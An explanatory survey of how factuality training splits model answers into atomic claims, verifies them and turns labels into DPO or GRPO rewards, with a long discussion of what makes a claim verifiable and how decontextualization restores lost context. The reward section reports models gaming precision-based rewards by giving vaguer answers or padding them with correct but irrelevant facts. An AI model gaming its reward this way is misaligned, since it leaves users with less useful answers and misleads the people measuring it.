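# Claim verifiability in factuality training: why claims that lack context get unreliable correctness labels

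## How a long answer is turned into labelled claims and a training reward

Factuality training adjusts a large language model so that its longer answers contain fewer false statements. Having people check every answer produced during training would be too slow and expensive, so an automatic system does it. The system splits each answer into short statements, called atomic claims, looks for evidence on each one and labels it correct or incorrect. Training then makes answers with better labels more likely. Some claims lose necessary context when the answer is split. For instance, an answer about a pharmaceutical company yields the claim "The company was founded in 2018", but the company's name appears only in an earlier sentence. Nobody can check this claim on its own, because it is true of many companies but not others. The system may still label it, and training uses that label like any other.

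### From an answer to a score

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, in *FactBench* (2024), use a six-sentence text about this company, Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical, to show a language model how to split an answer. (FactBench is a set of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations that tend to draw false or inconclusive answers out of models. The example sits in the instructions for VERIFY, the checking pipeline that comes with it.) The first step, decomposition, turns the six sentences into 22 units, among them these:

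| Extracted unit | Type |
| --- | --- |
| Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd. is based in China | Fact |
| The company is located in Hangzhou | Fact |
| The company was founded in 2018 | Fact |
| Hangzhou is a city | Fact |
| Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd. is a reputable pharmaceutical company | Claim |
| The company is committed to innovation | Claim |

The types show what kind of statement each unit makes, not whether it is true. "Fact" marks an objective statement of the sort that someone could prove or verify, and "Claim" marks one that expresses a view or depends on its context. Both types go on to the fact-check, while questions, instructions and disclaimers are left out. Most other work calls everything that is fact-checked a claim. Ten of the 22 units refer to the firm only as "the company", and the one about 2018 is still labelled a Fact.

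Long answers are split into claims because a sentence often mixes true and false material, and a single label for the whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

Evidence retrieval comes next. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) paste the claim into Google Search and keep up to ten results, each with its title, snippet and link. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues first have a model rewrite each unit so that it can stand alone. This step, called decontextualization, should put the company's name back into "The company was founded in 2018". Without the name, a search for that sentence can only return pages about whichever companies the search engine ranks first. The model then writes a query, reads the results and writes a better query, for five rounds.

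A verifier, usually another language model, then compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported if the evidence supports every part of it, contradicted if the evidence goes against any part, and inconclusive if the evidence is missing or conflicting. Human annotators who applied this rule to 320 claims marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". The verdict then becomes a correctness label, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, so a 0 seldom means that anyone found the claim false. VERIFY keeps the distinction, with separate labels for unsupported and undecidable units.

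The last step, aggregation, turns the labels into one number for the whole answer. The usual choice is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the verifier labels supported:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

where $S$ counts the supported claims and $T$ counts all the claims. Suppose (the verdicts are invented) that the verifier supports 16 of the 22 Huafang units. Precision is then 16/22, or about 0.73. An undecidable unit adds to $T$ and not to $S$, so it lowers precision exactly as much as a false one does, even in a pipeline that keeps the two labels apart. If the verifier changed its mind about the founding date and nothing else, precision would move by 1/22, about 4.5 percentage points.

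### Where the pipeline came from

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to grade biographies. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators correct a machine-made list of atomic facts for each answer, and had other annotators check every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%. Human annotation cost about $4 per answer, so they also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's score to within 2 percentage points of the human result.

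Their definition explicitly assumes that whether the source supports a fact is "undebatable", that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well, since biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements. The assumptions became a problem mainly when other researchers applied the method to other kinds of text.

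SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, was the best-known attempt to do so. It replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and reuses FActScore's splitting prompt. It then adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. The discarding step tests only for relevance, so a relevant claim that nobody could check still goes to the verifier.

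Song and colleagues argued that FActScore and SAFE assume evidence could plausibly prove or disprove every claim, and that this assumption fails outside biographies. Their annotators found that SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "All My Sons has key themes". They also cite "His notable film credits include The Game", from a FActScore biography, which doesn't say who "his" refers to. Each such claim can lower the answer's score whether or not the answer contained an error. Their metric, VeriScore, therefore extracts only claims that it counts as verifiable, and it gives the extracting model up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence so that the model can fill in names.

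Three annotators compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore in 360 judgments and preferred SAFE's in only 26. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

All three systems are old for this field, but VeriScore's design is still used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses it to produce the 0-or-1 labels for a training method that also teaches a model to state its confidence. The verifier in *DeepFact* (2026) judges whole sentences rather than smaller claims, with the full report as context, to limit the noise from imperfect claim extraction.

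### From labels to a training signal

A score grades an answer, but training needs something that says which way to change the model. One route goes through pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which one answer is marked as better. The pairs can come from human raters. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, let FActScore make the choice instead. They sampled ten short biographies of each person from a model, scored them all, and in every possible pair preferred the one with the larger share of supported claims. Ten answers make 45 pairs, less any ties. The model then trains to lower the loss

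$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with both measured against the copy.

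The formula does not include precision. The claim labels only determine which answer is $y_w$, so it makes no difference whether that answer wins by one claim or by ten. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) guard against narrow wins by generating ten answers per prompt and keeping only the pair with the widest gap in precision. They require the gap to exceed 0.1 and the two lengths to differ by no more than about a tenth. They limit the length difference because the more precise answer tends to be shorter, and a model trained on such pairs can learn to be brief instead of accurate.

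The other route is online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new answers and learns from their scores as it goes. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and its score is the reward. The common algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of rollout $i$ receives the advantage

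$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Chen and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which keeps only the numerator.

If four answers to one prompt each contain 20 claims, and the verifier supports 12, 14, 15 and 19 of them, using precision as the reward gives 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95. The mean is 0.75, so the numerators (reward minus mean) are −0.15, −0.05, 0 and +0.20. If a stricter verifier withdraws support from two claims in every answer, all four rewards and their mean drop by 0.10, and the numerators don't change. If it withdraws support from two claims in the best answer only, the mean falls to 0.725, and the third answer's numerator rises from 0 to +0.025 even though its own labels have not changed. Subtracting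 the mean leaves only the differences within a group, so the model gets no signal about how well the group did as a whole or how it compares with the answers to another prompt.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes rewards that are simply right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are right, the update pushes the model away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones, scaled by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 when the answers split evenly, about 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so the model learns nothing from a unanimous group. The proof does not cover fractional rewards such as precision, but subtracting the mean works the same way for them. Because fractional rewards tie less often than right-or-wrong ones,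 fewer groups should produce no update.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives small reward differences between rollouts the same weight as large ones. If every gap in the example were a tenth as large, so that the rewards were 0.735, 0.745, 0.75 and 0.77, the original GRPO formula would return the same four advantages. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the division removes this bias but also gives less weight to prompts on which only a few answers succeed, and those may be worth learning from.

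Precision alone makes a poor reward, whichever formula follows it. Chen and colleagues found that a model which trains on it writes shorter and vaguer answers, because one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Rewarding detail as well opens another escape. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed a great many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three terms:

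$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{win})$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims (the $S$ of the precision formula), and the last term adds to the reward when a judging model rates the answer above one from a reference model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and general quality count. Two of the three terms depend directly on claim labels. Chen and colleagues also had to cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds before they could use it in the training loop.

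Chen and colleagues report that precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, with 23% more supported facts per answer. No outside group has confirmed these gains so far. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality-training methods, including this one, and could not fully reproduce any of them. On a common benchmark, they found no significant improvement over the untrained model, apart from two cases on long answers. Their rerun of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, but it used a tenth of the published amount of training, so the result is weak evidence about what the full run achieves. It is harder to dismiss their finding that 36% of the biographies from the model they trained with this reward contained supported claims that the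 question had not called for.

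## What it means for a claim to be verifiable

A claim is verifiable if evidence could show whether it is true or false. A false claim such as "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is therefore verifiable. A true sentence can be unverifiable if nobody can tell what it is about. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they differ over how specific a claim has to be and how much of the surrounding text a checker may use to fill in what the claim leaves out.

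### The published definitions

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out factual claims in political speeches. It counts a statement as verifiable if it gives enough specific information to guide fact-checkers to evidence. An opinion can qualify if it contains a checkable assertion, as "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" does. The definition doesn't consider a claim's importance. Many earlier datasets instead label sentences as "check-worthy", a judgment that varies with the reader's knowledge and politics. One such dataset labels a tweet about Italy's national lockdown as not check-worthy, though it is verifiable.

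Song and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it "can plausibly be proven true or false". Their guideline is that a claim should describe a single event or state and include every detail, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify the things involved. One of their examples is "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." Ni and colleagues focus on whether a checker knows where to look, while Song and colleagues focus on whether the search could produce a verdict. Usually a claim passes both tests or fails both. The claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct may be an exception, because a checker knows which histories to consult but historians may never settle what precedent it set.

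Fatahi Bayat and colleagues adopt Ni and colleagues' definition and divide verifiable statements into two groups. A checker can compare a context-independent statement directly with a source, as with the graphics card specification "RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 Gbps". A context-dependent statement needs further information. Their example is that the RTX 3060 and the RTX 3060 Ti differ in bandwidth by a "relatively small" amount, which a checker can judge only with both figures and some idea of what counts as small. They call both groups verifiable, even though nobody can check the second example without this information.

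That example names both cards but gives no standard for what counts as a small difference, whereas "She won the best actress award" leaves out who won. An earlier sentence of the answer will often supply her name, but it will rarely supply such a standard. Confusingly, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use "Dependent" in their human study for units that are *not* verifiable and self-contained, and the actress sentence is one of their examples.

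Other researchers use "verifiable" in nearly the opposite way. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) shows its verifier the whole answer, and its checking prompt classes a claim that needs additional context as "not verifiable". For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered test statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, had a language model read each one alone, and removed those that were purely subjective or depended on context or time. They removed "This is not considered overpopulation", for example, because it is unclear what "this" refers to.

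Seo and colleagues' filter removed about 42% of the examples, so the choice of definition matters a lot. In samples of 100 statements per benchmark, the filter rejected 85 from one and 6 from another. These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers wanted a clean set and accepted losing some good statements.

Two training and checking methods avoid the conflict by treating verifiability and clear meaning as separate requirements. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has one output for a sentence with no verifiable content and another, "Cannot be decontextualized", for a sentence that still has several reasonable meanings after the model consults the question and context. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "objectively verifiable" and "explicit meaning" as separate conditions for an extracted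 claim.

A definition that fits all these uses has to mention the context. A claim is verifiable *relative to a given context* if it meets two conditions:

1. The claim and the context together settle who or what it is about, when, how widely it applies and by what standard, closely enough that two careful checkers would test the same thing.
2. Some possible evidence would decide that test.

The definition covers only claims that are verifiable on their own if the context is empty. If the context is the question and the full answer, it also covers context-dependent claims like the one about the actress, provided that the answer names her and the award. A verifier that is given only the claim and some search results has an empty context, so only the stricter version of the definition applies.

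### Five conditions that a low score can hide

A claim may go unsupported for quite different reasons, and some checkable claims look suspicious merely because their wording is loose.

| Condition | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-specified | "She won the best actress award" | The person, the award and the year, if the question or answer supplies them |
| Subjective | A Debian handbook is "a solid foundation" | Nothing, unless the writer states a standard |
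| Vague but checkable | Police killed "several" demonstrators at a named plant on a named day | Ordinary historical evidence, except in borderline cases |
| Lacking available evidence | A retailer's average sale in a stated period was $89.11 | A document that gives the figure |
| False | LLaMA supports models from Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft | Existing documentation, since LLaMA is itself a family of models |

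In the handbook example, VERIFY, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' pipeline, confused two of these by treating a subjective claim as one that lacked evidence. It found one source that called the book nice but faulted its lack of depth, and it labelled the claim undecidable for insufficient evidence. More reviews would not have helped, because readers want different things from a foundation.

A claim that is unverifiable on its own can prove false once its context is restored. Liu and Wang give the example of a user who asks for the next three items in the series hydrogen, lithium, boron. The model's reply yields the claim that "the series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which they classify as unverifiable because it doesn't identify the series. With the question restored, the claim is verifiable and false, because the first three elements are hydrogen, helium and lithium.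 Discarding it as unverifiable would therefore miss a factual error.

### Vague claims and under-specified claims

Liu and Wang teach a model to attach a confidence to each claim, partly by showing it hand-made demonstrations. One of these is an answer about the Haymarket Riot, which took place in Chicago in 1886. It contains the claim that police killed two demonstrators at the McCormick Reaper Plant on May 3, 1886, with a confidence of 0.4. The next claim says that police killed "several" demonstrators there on that day, and its confidence is 0.95. The reasoning in the demonstration is that sources disagree about the exact number. (The confidences are part of a worked example, so they don't measure anything.)

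Both claims name the place and the date, and a checker would consult the same histories for either one. They differ only in how many death tolls would make them true. "Several" is safer than "two" because it fits more of the possible numbers. If police killed four people, "several" is right and "two" is wrong, whereas if they killed exactly two, "two" is right and careful readers might disagree about whether "several" is.

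Without the place and date, the first claim becomes "Two demonstrators were killed". The number is as precise as before, but the claim is now true of many strikes and false of many others, so nobody can check it. An under-specified claim like this leaves open which facts are relevant. Vagueness is a separate fault, in which the boundary between the facts that would make a claim true and those that would make it false is unclear. A claim can have either fault without the other. A verifiability test used in training could therefore remove "Two demonstrators were killed", but it should accept the claim that "several demonstrators" were killed at the named plant, so it would not stop a model from switching to vaguer answers.

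### Judging in principle and judging with the evidence at hand

The average-sale claim in the table comes from *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), which compares machine-written memos with company filings. The paper labels the claim "unverified" because the supplied documents contain no matching figure. Another claim in the same memo, that the company did not disclose its comparable sales growth, is "refuted" because the filing does disclose it. Both claims are precise and, given the company and the period, verifiable in principle, but the supplied documents were enough to decide only the second.

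In search-based pipelines, an "inconclusive" label often depends on the search results as much as on the claim. Song and colleagues' annotators judged claims only from search results and marked 135 of them as inconclusive. For 128 of these, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the other 7, the results conflicted.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim is too general to verify or the annotators just didn't find the evidence. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that a systematic review on sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine appeared in the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* in 2019. They call it too general to verify because it doesn't identify the review. But read literally, the claim is only that such a review exists. Finding one would prove it, and going through the journal's 2019 issues without finding one would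 refute it. On that reading, the claim is specific enough, and the annotators only lacked the right search result.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured how often claims labelled undecidable are in fact true. Two annotators examined 570 units that VERIFY had labelled undecidable, from 100 answers by four models, and agreed 85.5% of the time. They found 57% of the units factual, ranging from 51.0% for Llama3.1-405B-Instruct to 68.4% for GPT-4o. At least those units were verifiable in practice by people willing to persist. The remaining 43% are harder to interpret because the annotators sorted units only into factual and not factual, so claims too unclear to judge would presumably be grouped with false ones.

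*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) ties verifiability to available sources. Its extraction prompt calls for claims that someone could look up in a database, official documentation, a reputable forum or a reliable source such as Wikipedia. This rule is practical for a system that relies on search, but it makes verifiability depend on what people have written down, so a precise claim about an obscure event may not qualify.

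### Hard cases

The claim "She won the best actress award" identifies neither the actress nor the award. Replacing "she" with the actress's name still leaves the award ambiguous, since she may have won one best actress award and lost another in the same year. A test that checks only for unresolved pronouns would pass the revised claim despite this ambiguity.

Claims about changing facts need a date. Ni and colleagues describe a tweet reporting that the petrol price fell by Rs 2.69 as citing verifiable facts. The tweet has a date, so a checker can look up the change. Without that date, the same words could describe any day on which the price fell by that amount, and Seo and colleagues' rule against time-dependent statements would exclude them. A present-tense claim in a model's answer is a little easier to date, since readers normally take it to be about the day of the answer. But the model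 may have learned the fact years earlier. In the FactBench preprint, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues mention such outdated knowledge as one source of undecidable units.

A claim that ranks something without naming a criterion may or may not be verifiable. Ni and colleagues accept "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because a checker can consult university rankings and surveys, although the speaker may only be expressing a feeling. This works for MIT because most plausible rankings lead to the same answer. If another university were 20th in one ranking and 150th in another, the same claim about it would have no single answer until someone chose a ranking. Verifiability can therefore depend on the facts as well as the wording, so a test based only on wording will sometimes misclassify claims.

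A conditional can be checked when it states a regularity. Anyone can test "If the pressure is one atmosphere, pure water boils at 100 °C." The checker has to keep the two halves together, because the second half alone is a broader claim that is false on a mountain. The counterfactual "If the police had not come to the Haymarket rally, nobody would have thrown the bomb" is clear about which people and events it refers to, but no record of what happened can settle what would have happened. Song and colleagues list hypotheticals among unverifiable content, which is reasonable for counterfactuals like this one but wrong for conditionals that state a regularity.

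A prediction can be specific before there is evidence to settle it. "The company will open a factory in Leipzig in 2030" satisfies both conditions of the definition if the context identifies the company, since records from 2030 will show whether it is true. A verifier working in 2026 can find at most an announcement of the plan, which would support a different claim, that the company intends to open a factory. The verifier should therefore label the prediction undecidable for now.

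### How far people agree

In a paper published at ACL 2025, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can recognize a self-contained, verifiable claim. They took four models' answers to the same 40 prompts and split these 160 answers into 4,467 units. Two annotators from a pool of three judged whether each unit was independent, meaning both verifiable and self-contained. Both annotators called 82.6% of the units independent, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

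Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. If two people each say "independent" most of the time, they will agree often even if they answer without reading. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of units on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

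The two published figures are nearly enough to work out how often the annotators agreed on each label, assuming that the kappa was computed over all the units together. The annotators must have split on about 10% of units and both said "dependent" for about 7%. That makes $p_o$ about 0.898 and $p_e$ about 0.784, and (0.898 − 0.784)/(1 − 0.784) gives 0.53. Overall agreement is about 90%, but at least one annotator called roughly 777 units dependent, and both did so for only about four in ten of these. People mostly agree on which claims are fine but much less on which ones to reject, and a filter has to get the rejections right.

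The study has two further limits. VERIFY had already dropped material that it classed as unverifiable and rewritten the remaining units to stand alone, so 82.6% is the share of units that passed after these repairs, and we can infer little from it about raw extracted claims. "Dependent" also covers both under-specified units and plainly unverifiable ones such as "I can provide you with some examples", so the study gives no separate rate for missing context. The same annotators agreed on 85.9% of their factuality labels, with a kappa of 0.57, which is about the same as their agreement on whether a unit could be judged at all.

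Ni and colleagues got somewhat higher agreement from two doctoral students who knew the field. The students' kappa was 0.69 on 816 sentences from governors' speeches and 0.58 on 140 tweets about COVID, and most disagreements came from cases where verifiability was ambiguous. These figures are only loosely comparable with FactBench's, because the students judged whether a sentence contained any verifiable fact rather than whether an extracted unit could stand alone, and because kappa tends to fall when one label dominates, as it did in FactBench.

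A claim can look clear by itself, yet people may disagree about it once they see the evidence. From the 1,749 examples left after their filter, Seo and colleagues inspected 344 for which a language model had given a plausible argument against the original label. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of these, partly because the selection favoured hard cases. After a second round, 159 examples remained ambiguous, or 9.1% of the whole set. The largest group (37.7%) involved incomplete or indirect information in the source document, and another 10.1% involved rounding, such as a claim that says 1000 when the document says 1000.3. A test applied to the claim alone could not detect problems like these.

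### A yes-or-no property or a matter of degree

Ni and colleagues imply that verifiability is a matter of degree when they write that "MIT is a good university" is "less verifiable" than a claim that cites the QS ranking, but their method gives each sentence a yes-or-no label. A language model first answers directly whether the sentence contains a verifiable fact, then answers again after reasoning step by step. Finally, it argues both sides and judges the debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. The first two answers count as one vote each and the two debate verdicts as half a vote each. The sentence counts as a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 of the 3 votes.

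When all the model's answers for a sentence matched, the method was much more accurate than the human experts. When the answers differed, it was less accurate than the experts, so a split vote is a useful warning that a case is doubtful. However, agreement measures how consistently one model answers, which is not quite the same as how verifiable the sentence is, since a model can be consistently wrong.

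Whether verifiability comes in degrees depends on what the claim lacks. If it lacks a name, verifiability is close to all-or-nothing. "The company was founded in 2018" is definitely true or false once the context identifies the company. If a claim lacks a standard, it can be more or less verifiable depending on the facts. Nearly everyone would accept that two cards' bandwidths differ by a "relatively small" amount if they were 1% apart, and reject it if one were three times the other. At 20% apart, people would disagree, and a yes-or-no label would depend mostly on who was asked.

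## How splitting an answer removes context, and how rewriting restores it

A sentence's meaning depends partly on the sentences around it. Splitting an answer into claims removes this context, so most pipelines then rewrite each claim to restore it. Early work on this rewriting focused on names. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) studied claims about people who share a name with someone else, and *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) studied biographies, where splitting often leaves a "he" or "she" without the name it refers to. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) studied answers on a wider range of topics and also considered lost dates, conditions and settings.

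### What goes missing

| What is lost | In the answer | After splitting | Example from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a pronoun or description refers to | A biography of Quentin Tarantino calls him an influential director in 1930s cinema | "He was a director" | Wanner and colleagues |
| Which bearer of a name | A text about Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships | Ann Jansson won a medal there | Gunjal and Durrett |
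| Date and source | As of 2023, and according to a cited study, the net worth of the top 1% in the U.S. is about $10 million | The net worth of the top 1% in the U.S. is about $10 million | Liu and colleagues |
| Condition | Gold could lose 20–50% of its price if demand for gold jewelry disappeared | "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" | Liu and colleagues |
| Second term of a comparison | A train or bus takes longer than a flight | "Taking the train or the bus would be a longer journey" | Liu and colleagues |
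| Link between sentences | Google lets employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects, and this policy led to Gmail | The policy led to some popular products; Gmail is a popular product | Metropolitansky and Larson |

A check that looks at the claim alone can catch leftover pronouns, as in "He was a director", but it has little chance of catching a lost condition. The claim about gold looks complete, and only a comparison with the answer shows that its condition is missing. Shared names are nearly as hard to spot. The claim about Ann Jansson seems specific because it gives her full name, but an athlete of the same name did win a medal. A verifier can therefore find good evidence for the claim even though it is false of the footballer.

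Descriptions such as "the sitcom" cause the same kind of error. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, a verifier accepted the claim that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor. Perry did star in sitcoms, but not in *The Matt Payne Show*, the one the claim was about. The verifier rejected the claim when it included that title.

A claim can also lose the context of the original statement. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the topic of electric vehicles. A search may find Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier would then reject the claim, even though the answer was only about his views on regulating electric vehicles.

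When splitting removes a link, an error can go unnoticed. Suppose Google's 20% policy led to Google News but had nothing to do with Gmail. The answer would contain a mistake, but both claims in the table would still be true.

### Why finer splitting loses more

A sentence needs to identify its subject only once, but each claim split from it has to identify the subject again. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about how the actor Liam Neeson became known through *Schindler's List*. The sentence contains two pronouns for Neeson, "he" and "his", but four of the six resulting claims contain one, so a rewriter has to restore his name four times and can fail each time. One of the four, "He gained recognition for his starring role", also omits the film. Another of their methods restores the name in a similar claim but leaves "a starring role" unchanged, so the claim would still be true if a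 different film had made Neeson famous.

Splitting an answer into smaller claims can also lose the connections between its parts. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's study explained that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. An extractor turned this into six claims, including that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected versions of faulty genes, and that it targets affected cells or tissues. The extractor dropped the word "by", so none of the claims identifies delivering corrected genes as the means of treatment.

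Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This can be split into one claim for each state, but an extractor could go on to produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim, partly for this reason and partly because earlier studies did not find that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

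Longer claims keep more of the original wording, including words such as "because" and "after". In Liu and colleagues' comparison of extractors, VERIFY produced fewer than 20 claims per answer and missed 0.51 links of time or cause. Their own method produced 32.3 claims and missed 0.76, even though it has a step for recovering links. But errors are harder to locate in longer claims.

### How VeriFact finds and repairs incomplete claims

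Liu and colleagues first measured how often claims remain incomplete after ordinary rewriting. They took 14 prompts from FactBench, collected answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, and ran SAFE's extractor on the answers. Four annotators checked the resulting 451 claims and found 12.68% of them, or about 57, incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition (a category that also includes dates and sources), 38% had an ambiguous reference, and 6% were missing a second term. Better handling of names would therefore have repaired well under half of the incomplete claims.

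The annotators also looked for "missing facts", links of time or cause that no extracted claim expresses. They found an average of 1.24 missing facts and 24.5 claims per answer. The sample was small, and the counting rule was biased towards finding faults, since a claim counted as incomplete if even one annotator marked it so with high confidence.

VeriFact, the method that Liu and colleagues built from this study, adds a repair stage to SAFE's extractor:

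1. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B) compare each claim with the answer. Each one decides whether the claim is incomplete, names the kind of fault and gives a reason. A flag from any one model sends the claim to repair.
2. A program finds the longest stretch of text that each claim shares with the answer, and marks whatever no claim covers. The models judge whether an uncovered phrase, such as "due to", expresses a link of time or cause, and they check that no other claim already expresses it.
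3. A model rewrites each faulty claim. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the claim, the kind of fault and the reason, and tells it to add as few words as possible, all from the answer.
4. For each missing link, a model writes a new claim.

In the prompt's own example, the claim about the train and the bus gains the words "compared to flying".

Working alone, each of the three models often disagrees with the annotators (kappas from 0.33 to 0.48) and finds between 62.5% and 75% of the incomplete claims. Pooling their flags raises this to 89% but also produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues accept these because they expect an already complete claim to stay correct after an unnecessary rewrite, which depends on the rewriter adding nothing harmful.

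They then compared VeriFact with four older extractors:

| Extractor | Incomplete claims | Missing links per answer | Human-written claims covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

FActScore does worst on completeness because it has no rewriting step. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose answers on which SAFE made many mistakes. This is why SAFE's 56.7% is far above the 12.68% in the first study, and why none of these percentages applies to ordinary answers.

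GPT-4o was used to judge which claims were incomplete, and it is also one of VeriFact's three detectors, which might have favoured VeriFact. But a version that used only the other two models still left just 26.3% of claims incomplete, so this overlap probably explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that the four older extractors all ran on a GPT-3.5 model from 2023, while VeriFact's repair stage used newer models, so some of the improvement may come from the models. The missing context does affect the verifier's labels, which changed for about a quarter of the faulty claims once annotators had completed them by hand.

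### Rewriting a claim step by step

Wanner and colleagues list four kinds of edit for making a sentence stand alone, taken from Choi and colleagues (2021). An editor can replace pronouns and fill in partial names, delete connecting words, insert a phrase that gives the scope, or add background information. These edits sometimes conflict. Deleting "therefore" makes a claim read better on its own, but it also removes the kind of link that VeriFact is designed to recover.

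In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' graphics-card example, splitting an answer produces the claim "The difference is relatively small". The rewriter first has to identify the missing details, which are what differs and which things are being compared. It then searches the question and the rest of the answer and finds that the comparison is between the memory bandwidths of the RTX 3060 and the RTX 3060 Ti. Finally, it rewrites the claim to state that the difference in memory bandwidth between the two cards is relatively small.

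A checker can now tell which specifications to look up, but the claim still lacks a standard for "relatively small" because the answer never gave one. Rewriting can restore only information that was in the original answer. If the rewriter invented a threshold, the checker would be checking something the model had not claimed.

The rewriter also needs the part of the answer that contains the missing context. SAFE's rewriter gets the whole answer, while VeriScore's gets only a few neighbouring sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson give their own extractor five preceding sentences and point out that this can be too few for long lists. For example, the item "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be advice, which nobody can verify, or something a particular company has done. The line that introduces the list would usually show which, but it may be more than five sentences earlier.

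### How much context to add

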